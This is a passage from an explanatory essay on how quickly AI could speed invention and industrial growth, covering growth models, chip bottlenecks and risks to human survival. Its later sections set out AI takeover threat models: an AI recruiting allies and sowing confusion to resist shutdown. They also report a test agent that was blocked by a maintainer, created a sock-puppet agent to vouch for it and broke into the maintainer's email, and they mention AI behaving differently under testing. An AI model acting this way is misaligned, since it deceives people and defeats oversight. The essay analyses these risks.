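| AI that also predicts ageing from two weeks of data | 3 | 1.5 months | 20 months | 25 months |
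| The same AI, with no final check | 3 | 1.5 months | None | 5 months |

An AI that thinks almost instantly saves only 20 of the 110 months. If it also needs fewer rounds, it saves another four years. The total falls below a year only if the AI can predict how a battery will age and its users trust the prediction enough to skip the final check. Skipping the check might be sensible for a slightly altered version of a familiar battery, but it would be a gamble for a new chemistry, because nobody would have seen one fail after ten years. Even the 20-month test could miss some failures, since some materials slowly break down whether or not anyone uses the battery.

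The months view is therefore more plausible for inventions that succeed or fail quickly. A machine that only has to work for an hour doesn't need a 20-year guarantee, and an AI building something for its own use might accept risks that a battery company would not.

### AI results in physics and protein design

Theoretical physics is a good test of how far AI can get by calculation alone. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. One asked for the size of the disturbances that develop as a fluid flows over a flat plate. Another asked how often axions, which are hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that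 the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Without web access, the model solved 46.

So AI can already do much of a designer's calculating, quickly and very cheaply. But these were "turn-the-crank" problems, which require applying known techniques to a clearly stated question. Chandra and colleagues say AI agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at choosing problems and at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard.

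The one problem Astra failed required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it. An AI trying to discover new principles from old data would have to do something similar, though a single failure on a question that involved some wordplay is weak evidence. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the theories would hold inside a new kind of machine, because the graders compared the answers with other calculations, not with experiments.

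Protein designs do have to be tested in experiments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22 to 35% of individual designs binding. These rates are hard to compare because some targets are much easier to bind than others.

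An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If every design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 26 designs would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.891^26). One round of testing would usually be enough, which is evidence that AI can replace some trial and error.

A nanofactory would be much harder, because many new parts would have to work together. If each of ten new parts had a 10.9% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be about one in four billion. GPT-6 did better when it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 70% of the new sequences bound. At that rate, all ten parts would still work only about 3% of the time. For the whole machine to work nine times out of ten, each part would need a 99% chance of working. Engineers would avoid these odds by testing the parts separately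 and assembling the ones that worked, which is still trial and error but might take only a few rounds.

A useful protein also has to do more than bind. A drug must survive in the body without harming it, and a molecular factory would need parts that move and assemble other parts. Protein designers can learn from decades of measured structures, so their success is weak evidence of how AI would do in a field with hardly any data.

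### Why ideas are piling up

Some scientists who use AI are already coming up with hypotheses faster than their laboratories can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and fewer said it had shrunk.

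In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that researchers in computational fields can test an idea on a computer. In physical fields, checking the AI's answer often means doing the experiment.

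Robots could relieve some of this pressure, but they are not close to doing so across science. Hall quotes James Zou, a Stanford scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI. Zou says physical automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and animal experiments are much harder to automate.

The years view predicts this kind of queue in the early stages, but the survey is weak evidence against the months view. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and they were using today's assistants. A superintelligence might propose fewer experiments and choose them far better. A backlog can also grow because AI suggests many mediocre ideas. The study didn't measure the quality of the ideas, though Codreanu suspects many are worth testing.

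Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how research output would change if AI took over more of the work. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI's present abilities could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical could raise it at most 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. They fit well with the view that change will take years, but they assume the physical steps remain, and people who expect change within months think a superintelligence could do without most of those steps.

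### What would change each side's mind

A failed design from today's AI is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about a superintelligence. A trend would be harder to dismiss. Suppose AI became far better than the best scientists at calculation and AI research, but still needed about as many rounds of testing as a good human team to get a new kind of machine working. That would be strong evidence that intelligence can't replace most experiments, and the months view would lose much of its support.

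If AI repeatedly designed unfamiliar machines that worked on the first or second attempt, people who expect a century of progress to take a decade should expect it sooner. A convincing case would be a molecular machine with several moving parts, unlike anything in nature or the scientific literature, that performed as the AI had predicted before anyone built it. One success could be luck or selective reporting, but several in fields with little existing data, with every failed design reported too, would make it much more plausible that AI could invent centuries of technology within months.

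## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

New machines have little effect on the world until they are built in large numbers. Today, a country can run only as many factories as it has people to staff. If robots could do that work, they could build more factories and more robots to staff them. Physical production would then grow faster and faster without human labour, a process called an industrial explosion.

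In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch how automated industry might grow. They call it "a rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in a four-part series that began with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). All three conclude that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using today's technology, compared with about 35 years for the richest countries now.

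### From guided workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to take off later and more slowly than AI research. Companies have far less data on physical work than on office work, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

At first, people would still do the manual work, but AI would direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise each of them in real time and reorganise the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that running every firm as well as the best ones could triple total output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round down to 10. In their summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they write that this increase could happen within a few years.

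A tenfold gain looks too high. The best firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers, and AI advice would not supply the machines or locations. Binder later used data on American factories in which a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumed that AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Making ten times as many cars would also take roughly ten times as much steel, and better-directed workers could not get that much from the existing mines and furnaces.

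Next, robots would replace the human workers. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and eventually every machine it needs. Finally, Davidson and Hadshar imagine nanotechnology taking over from these larger machines, because smaller things can copy themselves faster.

They estimate the maximum speed from biology. In good conditions, some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think robots might eventually double in days or weeks. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but a rat relies on other organisms to make its food, while an industry that copied itself would have to make everything from raw materials, including steel and computer chips.

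### A first estimate of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting speed in two ways. The first compares American manufacturers' output with their physical capital. In 2022 they produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would take about two years to produce as much as they owned. (Their note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since Binder counts about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings in private American hands.) If every new machine immediately helped to make others, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years (0.69 × 5.4 / 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

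Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots are priced today on the expectation that their factories will last for years, while an industry that doubled every five months would have to build each new factory within weeks. Allowing for that, and for cheaper AI labour in the factories, they again arrive at about a year.

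If technology stayed fixed, the time it takes the number of robots to double would stay the same. It would shrink if robots became cheaper to make as industry gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If that took three doublings, the average for the whole economy, and the first doubling took a year, robots would be doubling every six months by the end of year three and every three months by the middle of year five.

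They also calculate that the doubling time would fall below a day before Earth ran out of room for robots. That seems to depend on a very favourable learning rate. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings in the number of robots, it would take about 25 doublings to fall from a year to a day. By then, a million robots would have become nearly 50 trillion. If each used a kilowatt, as Binder assumes, the total would be more than 2,500 times the power the world uses now. The robots would have to become much smaller or more efficient.

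Both methods for estimating the starting speed also add up all output in dollars, which treats products as interchangeable. Breakfast cereal, for example, counts toward manufacturing output but can't be used to build machines such as lathes.

### How a two-industry economy grows

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) avoids this problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points (Binder, 2026).

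The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. A simple example shows how his method works. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines need no human workers. A machine in a steel mill produces 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop builds two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. If both industries grow at the same rate *g*, then

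steel output = 5 × machine output

machine output = *g* × (0.1 × steel output + 0.5 × machine output).

The first equation means the workshops use all the steel. The second means they build just enough new machines to expand both industries. A mill needs a tenth of a machine for each tonne of steel it makes a year, and a workshop needs half a machine for each machine it builds a year. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *g* = 1, which means a doubling time of just over eight months. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, *g* would fall to 0.9.

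To grow this fast, the economy needs half its machines in the steel mills and half in the workshops. If 90 out of 100 start in the mills, they make far more steel than the workshops can use, and the stock of machines grows at only 20% a year at first. Sending every new machine to the workshops would fix the imbalance in about 13 months.

For many industries, the same calculation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

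Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials and services each one uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings each one needs. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* that satisfies this equation when every industry grows at the same rate.

### Ten and a half months

Binder applies this to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, the latest year with full detail. He keeps the production methods of that year and changes only who does the work. If labour cost nothing and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. Running them day and night with realistic breaks for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, would raise the rate to 0.85.

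He then adds the cost of the new workers. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case, and one server with eight AI chips does the thinking of more than a hundred people. The growth rate falls only slightly, to 0.788 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months (0.69 / 0.788 = 0.88 years). Robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output. Construction makes up almost a fifth, and machinery's share is 16 times what it is today.

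The table starts from that central case and shows how other assumptions change it.

| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| New buildings wait six months and equipment five weeks before use | 0.66 | 13 months |
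| All power comes from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All power comes from solar panels with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment, with similar waits | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Depletion of metal ores would slow growth only slightly. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and poorer ore takes more machinery per tonne of metal. But iron is abundant and matters much more to a growing industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer ores would cut the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

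People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and a fourfold increase in the world's factories and equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly at first. The solar figure is also too optimistic because it assumes four hours of storage, which is not enough to power a grid through the night, as Binder has acknowledged.

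Construction delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and in ten months the same steel could have helped double the economy. The table gives average waits, which Binder assumes are about half the construction time because some materials arrive only near the end. Even if new buildings tied up their materials for two years on average, as four-year projects would, the economy would still double in about 17 months.

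The last row doesn't combine the worst cases. As a rough check, suppose that solar power and construction delays each reduced growth by the proportion Binder finds for it separately, and that people consumed half of all output. The growth rate would be about 0.19, and output would double in a little over three and a half years. If robots and computing also cost ten times as much, doubling would take about six years. China grew about that fast in the mid-2000s, but it is still about six times the pace of the richest countries today. The estimate of rapid growth therefore holds even if some of these numbers are wrong, provided that machines can do the work.

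### Changing what the economy makes

The United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery, to start growing at the maximum rate. Like the toy economy with too many steel mills, it would first have to change what it produces. Binder modelled this transition using 71 larger groups of industries, and required that people's consumption never fall below its present level.

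Machinery and metal production would double within months, because the country starts with so little of either. Electricity would take much longer, because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. He finds that energy production could not double within the first two years, even with no construction delays and every spare dollar reinvested.

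Tearing down old buildings for materials would gain a few months at most. Most of them are homes, shops and offices that people still use, and they contain little that a machine factory needs. Saving and investing more wouldn't help much beyond a certain point, because investors can't buy machine tools that nobody has made yet. In the first years, investors would bid against one another for machines and builders, so the prices of physical goods would probably rise. More people might even work in factories until the robots arrived.

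Binder counts his four years from the day machines can do all the work. He leaves out any time investors would spend deciding whether to trust the robots, or engineers would spend learning to build factories with them. On the other hand, companies may have built many more robots and power stations by that day.

### Cheaper factories and a disposable power grid

Assuming the methods of 2017 is cautious, because people chose them for an economy of human workers. In the third part of his series, Binder removes the offices, car parks and driver's cabs that only people need. He also replaces durable equipment with cheaper versions. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold in 30 years, so it would hardly matter whether a machine lasted that long.

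Some older methods would become useful again. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, which makes sense when labour costs a lot. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less equipment per tonne, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. Binder chooses among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, adds the other savings, and reaches a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months.

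These savings are less certain than the original estimate. A factory without people plausibly needs no offices, but it is harder to know how cheaply someone could build a pump or crane that only had to last a year. Binder asked the AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper designers could make each kind of equipment, and he has no measurements to support its answers.

In the fourth part, he allows for decades of better engineering and looks for the physical limits on energy production. A power system cannot double faster than it produces the energy needed to build a copy of itself. He therefore designs a solar grid to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that machines roll out across the ground like the sheeting farmers put over crops. Batteries made mostly of iron store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres.

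In about ten days, such a grid would generate as much energy as was used to make it. Binder calculates that it could double in about 16 days, after including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building them. Even with factories like today's, it could double in about a month. One weak point is a catalyst in the batteries. It would have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.

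The design would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power use. A grid that doubled every 16 days would grow from today's level to that size in about 40 days. Companies could extract iodine from seawater and redesign the panels to avoid caesium, but both would take work.

A whole economy could not double every 16 days just because its power grid could. When Binder assumes that all energy is free but otherwise keeps today's equipment, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Steel and machine tool production then limits growth. His solar design is a good reason to think that energy need not restrict growth to one doubling a year, but he has not yet shown that factories for robots, vehicles and computer chips could copy themselves as quickly.

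### Computer chips as a bottleneck

Chips are the most likely exception. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that chip production will probably be the last part of AI development to be automated and the slowest to expand, because new chip factories take so long to build.

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed and has capable humanoid robots. Even then, the engineer expects growth in chip output to rise from 7% a year to only about 9% over the next two or three years. For the advanced chips that AI uses, growth would rise from 14% to about 17 or 18%.

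A new factory for advanced chips costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. These machines cost about $300 million each, weigh 180 tonnes and take a year or more to arrive. Wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, go through thousands of steps over several months. An error at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, so engineers have to make real wafers to find out what goes wrong. More robots inside the factory would hardly help, since machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs.

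These are good reasons to doubt that chip production would double in its first year. The forecast itself is weaker evidence, because the engineer calls it a guess and it covers only two or three years, whereas Binder's maximum rate applies after an economy has had time to rebuild itself. A slow process also limits output less than it seems to, because a company can run many copies of it at once. If one factory takes three years to build, building ten at the same time still takes about three years, if suppliers can equip them all. ASML's suppliers could not do that today. Robots working in those suppliers' factories might change that, but they would have to learn some of the most exacting work in manufacturing.

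How much chip production would limit growth depends on how many chips an AI worker needs. By Binder's central estimate, replacing 100 million people would take fewer than a million servers, containing about eight million AI chips. Companies already make millions of such chips. But the estimate depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, which could plausibly be up to about a hundred times as much as Binder's central figure. Then the same workforce would need 800 million chips, and chip production would limit how fast everything else could grow.

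Better software could make up for scarce chips. Suppose industry doubled five times at Binder's central rate, which would take about 4.4 years, while output of advanced chips grew at 18% a year. Industry would be 32 times as large, but chip output would only have doubled, so each AI worker would have to run on about a fifteenth as many chips. Software would have to cut the number of chips needed for a given ability almost in half every year. On the lower estimate from MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, that number falls each year to less than a third of what it was the year before. So chips could well delay the first doublings, but they would stop later ones only if software improved much more slowly than it has, or if AI workers needed far more computing than Binder assumes.

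### Who would buy it all?

Demand might not keep up with an economy that doubled every year, because people can use only so many cars. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and companies build factories because they expect to sell the output.

People would have a use for the first few doublings of output. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But people who had lost their wages to robots could not pay for much unless governments or the owners of the machines shared the proceeds.

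After that, growth would depend increasingly on owners who wanted more factories for their own sake or for the power they brought, including military power. Competition would give them a reason to keep investing even if consumers wanted none of the output. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Growth might stop much sooner if governments trusted one another or people preferred more free time to more things.

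### Would governments allow it?

Forethought introduced its interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, by saying that output could double annually even under "heavy regulation". That is true in the sense that the estimate includes what the American firms in the 2017 data paid to obey safety and environmental rules. But regulators in 2017 handled an economy that grew by about 2% a year. If companies applied to build 30 times as many mines and power lines, permit offices would need many more staff, or AI to help them. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI removes regulatory waits altogether.

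Binder expects rules to delay an industrial explosion but doubts they could prevent one. If one state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't. He also finds that a small initial investment would be enough. In a simple version of his model, putting 0.1% of GDP into automated industry doubles total output in about twelve years, compared with about five years with 13%.

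Competition is a strong reason to expect that some country would allow it. But no country makes everything such an industry needs, as ASML shows. Binder's equations leave out trade. If the few countries that control advanced chipmaking equipment agreed to restrict it, a permissive country elsewhere might have to spend years developing its own. The agreement would have to last even as the reward for breaking it grew every year.

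### Heat and land

Growth on Earth would eventually run into physical limits. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 18 terawatts. If energy use doubled six times and came from nuclear plants or fossil fuels, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2°C, not counting any warming from greenhouse gas emissions.

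Solar panels avoid most of this problem, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Binder calculates that covering all of Earth's land with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little more than eight doublings from today. People would object to the loss of land long before the panels covered all of it.

An industry that doubled its energy use every year would have less than a decade before it had to become much more efficient, slow down or move into space. By then it would be using 60 to 300 times as much energy as the world does now. These limits therefore hardly affect how fast an industrial explosion could begin, though they matter a great deal for how large it could become.

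### Possible, but how likely?

Vasco Grilo (2026), who shared Forethought's interview on a forum, thinks that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the calculations assume that machines can do all the work of producing goods and don't test whether they will be able to. Binder largely accepts this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

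He expects full automation because he thinks any AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Some remote jobs already require understanding space and motion and reacting in real time. In his August essay, he argues that hardware is good enough too, because a skilled enough mind can do a lot with even a crude hand. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple metal hooks.

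These examples show that clumsy hardware can do skilled work. They are weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply, for years, without breaking things. The Samsung engineer says that a robot could cause enormous losses by fitting the wrong seal in a chipmaking machine, and that factories would test robots for months before trusting them. The engineer doubts that human researchers would produce capable humanoids within ten years, though AI might speed them up. And if machines still couldn't do a few essential tasks in mining, construction or repair, the growth rates above would not apply until machines learned to do them or there were enough human workers to do them instead.

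The industry that would have to grow is still tiny. Binder describes today's production of general-purpose robots as near zero, and Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of all robots most recently took six years to double. In Binder's transition model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. If the world started with 20,000 humanoids, their number would have to double about every five months to reach 20 million in four years.

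That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because humanoids use much the same kinds of parts as cars, and the world already makes tens of millions of cars a year. Epoch AI studied the companies that supply those parts and judged that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous, which it hasn't so far. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, less than half of what Binder assumes a robot body would cost. If this robot could do a factory worker's job around the clock, it would pay for itself within weeks, and manufacturers would buy as many as Unitree could make.

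## How the speed of change affects human survival

Humans could lose control of AI whether it transforms the world in months or over decades. The speed affects how long people have to notice and correct a mistake, and how long AI would still need people to keep its machines running.

People could survive an AI takeover but have no power to change their situation. They could also die in huge numbers, in a war or a pandemic, without any AI taking over. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

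### Less time to correct mistakes

Suppose a government needs three years to recognise a danger, pass a law and start enforcing it. At today's pace of invention, the law is three years out of date when it takes effect. At ten times that pace, it would be the equivalent of thirty years out of date, as if rules written for the internet of 1996 took effect in 2026. At a hundred times the pace, it would be the equivalent of three centuries out of date.

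Christiano thinks AI may already be moving too fast for anyone to stop it in time. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If a company or government needed six months to halt development, it would have to begin before the effects looked serious. Mistakes are also getting harder to notice, because AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

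AI could help people respond faster. AI companies say they will move resources into alignment and security to deal with the risks their research creates. If AI did much of that work, safety research could speed up along with everything else. But when Wiblin interviewed Cotra about this plan in October 2025, he noted that no company had committed a particular share of its AI labour to it, and that the pressure to keep up with rivals could be irresistible.

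The plan also depends on safety research by AI systems that may be misaligned. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI will find a solution during the software intelligence explosion.

Some parts of the response would stay slow even with AI's help. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign it. They can save time by deciding in advance, for example, which test results would trigger a halt, but such preparation helps only with dangers that somebody has foreseen.

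### How a small lead becomes a large one

Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a country two years ahead of its rival makes four times as much. In general, the leader makes 2^(lead / doubling time) times as much as the follower. At the 35-year doubling time of today's richest countries, a two-year lead means about 4% more output. If output doubled every six months, the same lead would mean 16 times as much.

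Binder expects countries with an industrial lead to gain a military one. An automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, without any defence workers and with fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with enough raw materials could field more firepower than a much more populous one.

It is less clear whether that amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had far more than four times North Vietnam's output and still lost the war. It was also the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Nuclear weapons now protect weaker countries, because a government that can destroy several of its enemy's cities doesn't have to match its enemy's industrial output.

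A lead in technology could be more dangerous than a lead in production. If AI made a century of progress every year, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years of progress, about the gap between propeller-driven fighters and stealth bombers. A country that far ahead might find a way to locate every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile. Nobody knows whether either is possible. But a rival that feared them would have a reason to attack while its own weapons still worked, so a lead could start a war even if it never became decisive.

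Leads can also disappear through theft. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Theft would make it harder for one country to dominate the rest, but it would also make it harder to stop development. Christiano is particularly worried that the United States could decide further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the crucial technology. It would then have to choose between continuing anyway and letting the other country go ahead alone.

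### Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover

An AI might not need a larger industrial base than its rivals to take over. Christiano argued this in three lectures in Toronto, dated 9–11 November 2026 in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, and in an interview with Patel a few days later. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but says he speaks as a private citizen.

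A takeover, as he defines it, would leave anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems in charge, including the American president, as powerless as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition and three-year forecast, and the one-year figures come from Patel's interview.

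| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Companies develop AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Companies take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Development continues on its present course without slowing | About one in three |

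Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applies Christiano's coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so", although Christiano gave it for three years at full speed. Wilkins also quotes him giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment will disrupt people's ordinary lives within a year. That figure covers collateral damage as well as takeover, so it doesn't contradict the 10%.

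The takeover figures are roughly consistent with one another. A 50% risk over three years equals a steady risk of about 21% a year, and Christiano expects much of the danger to come after the first year. He hopes the true risk is lower because governments may slow development, but he says it would still be exceptionally high.

His scenario begins with companies automating AI research. More and better AI researchers then produce systems that people can't control. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

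Without any new factories, such an AI could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals off against one another, and spread confusion if a government tried to shut it down. The public might not know whether they were seeing an attack by an AI or an abuse of power by the government or a technology company.

There has already been a small example of an AI system deceiving people to reach a goal. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts that when a human maintainer blocked the agent, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

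The agent was trying to complete a test, so the case doesn't show an AI seeking power over people for its own sake, but it does fit Christiano's explanation of the danger. Training rewards a high score rather than a desire to help, and a more capable system might find that the surest way to get a high score is to get rid of anyone who could interfere.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence for a software intelligence explosion is too weak to justify high confidence. He gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 10 to 20% chance is high for an event that could end human control, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a serious plan either way.

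Christiano's estimates are personal judgements, and the step from superintelligence to overthrowing a government is the hardest part to assess. Governments command soldiers and can cut off the electricity, and an AI's human allies might change sides once they understood what they were helping. But these defences work only if officials recognise the threat and agree to act, which an AI in Christiano's scenario would try to prevent.

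### Could AI survive without people?

AI still depends on people to make its chips and keep the power on. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the milestone of self-sufficiency as the point when AI could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using machines that already exist, even if every human suddenly died.

At first, an advanced AI might run more copies of itself on the chips it already had by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would need robots to mine pure quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations to run them. It would also have to cope with surprises, such as a solar storm or pollution from its own factories, as Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

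Human survival may depend on progress in robotics, because an AI that had to keep running to achieve its goals would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before it was self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots, expects AI to need humans for much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

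Lee's main concern is robot upkeep. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week may cost more to repair than it earns. Even after someone builds a robot as capable as a person, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

He also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AI to be much better at working things out by trial and error.

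Lee's examples are good evidence that useful robots spread slowly through a market, but weaker evidence about an AI that was already in control. The sidewalk delivery robots spread slowly partly because the business made little money, and driverless taxis needed regulators' approval. An AI that ran the economy could ignore both problems, but it would still have to replace broken motors.

Cotra also points out that AI may not need robots to become self-sufficient. A superintelligence might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. On the months view, AI could therefore become self-sufficient long before there were enough humanoid robots to replace human workers.

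### How many people would AI need?

AI could become dangerous to human survival before it could do without people entirely. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough volunteers or force enough people to work for it, and its need for workers would no longer protect the rest of humanity.

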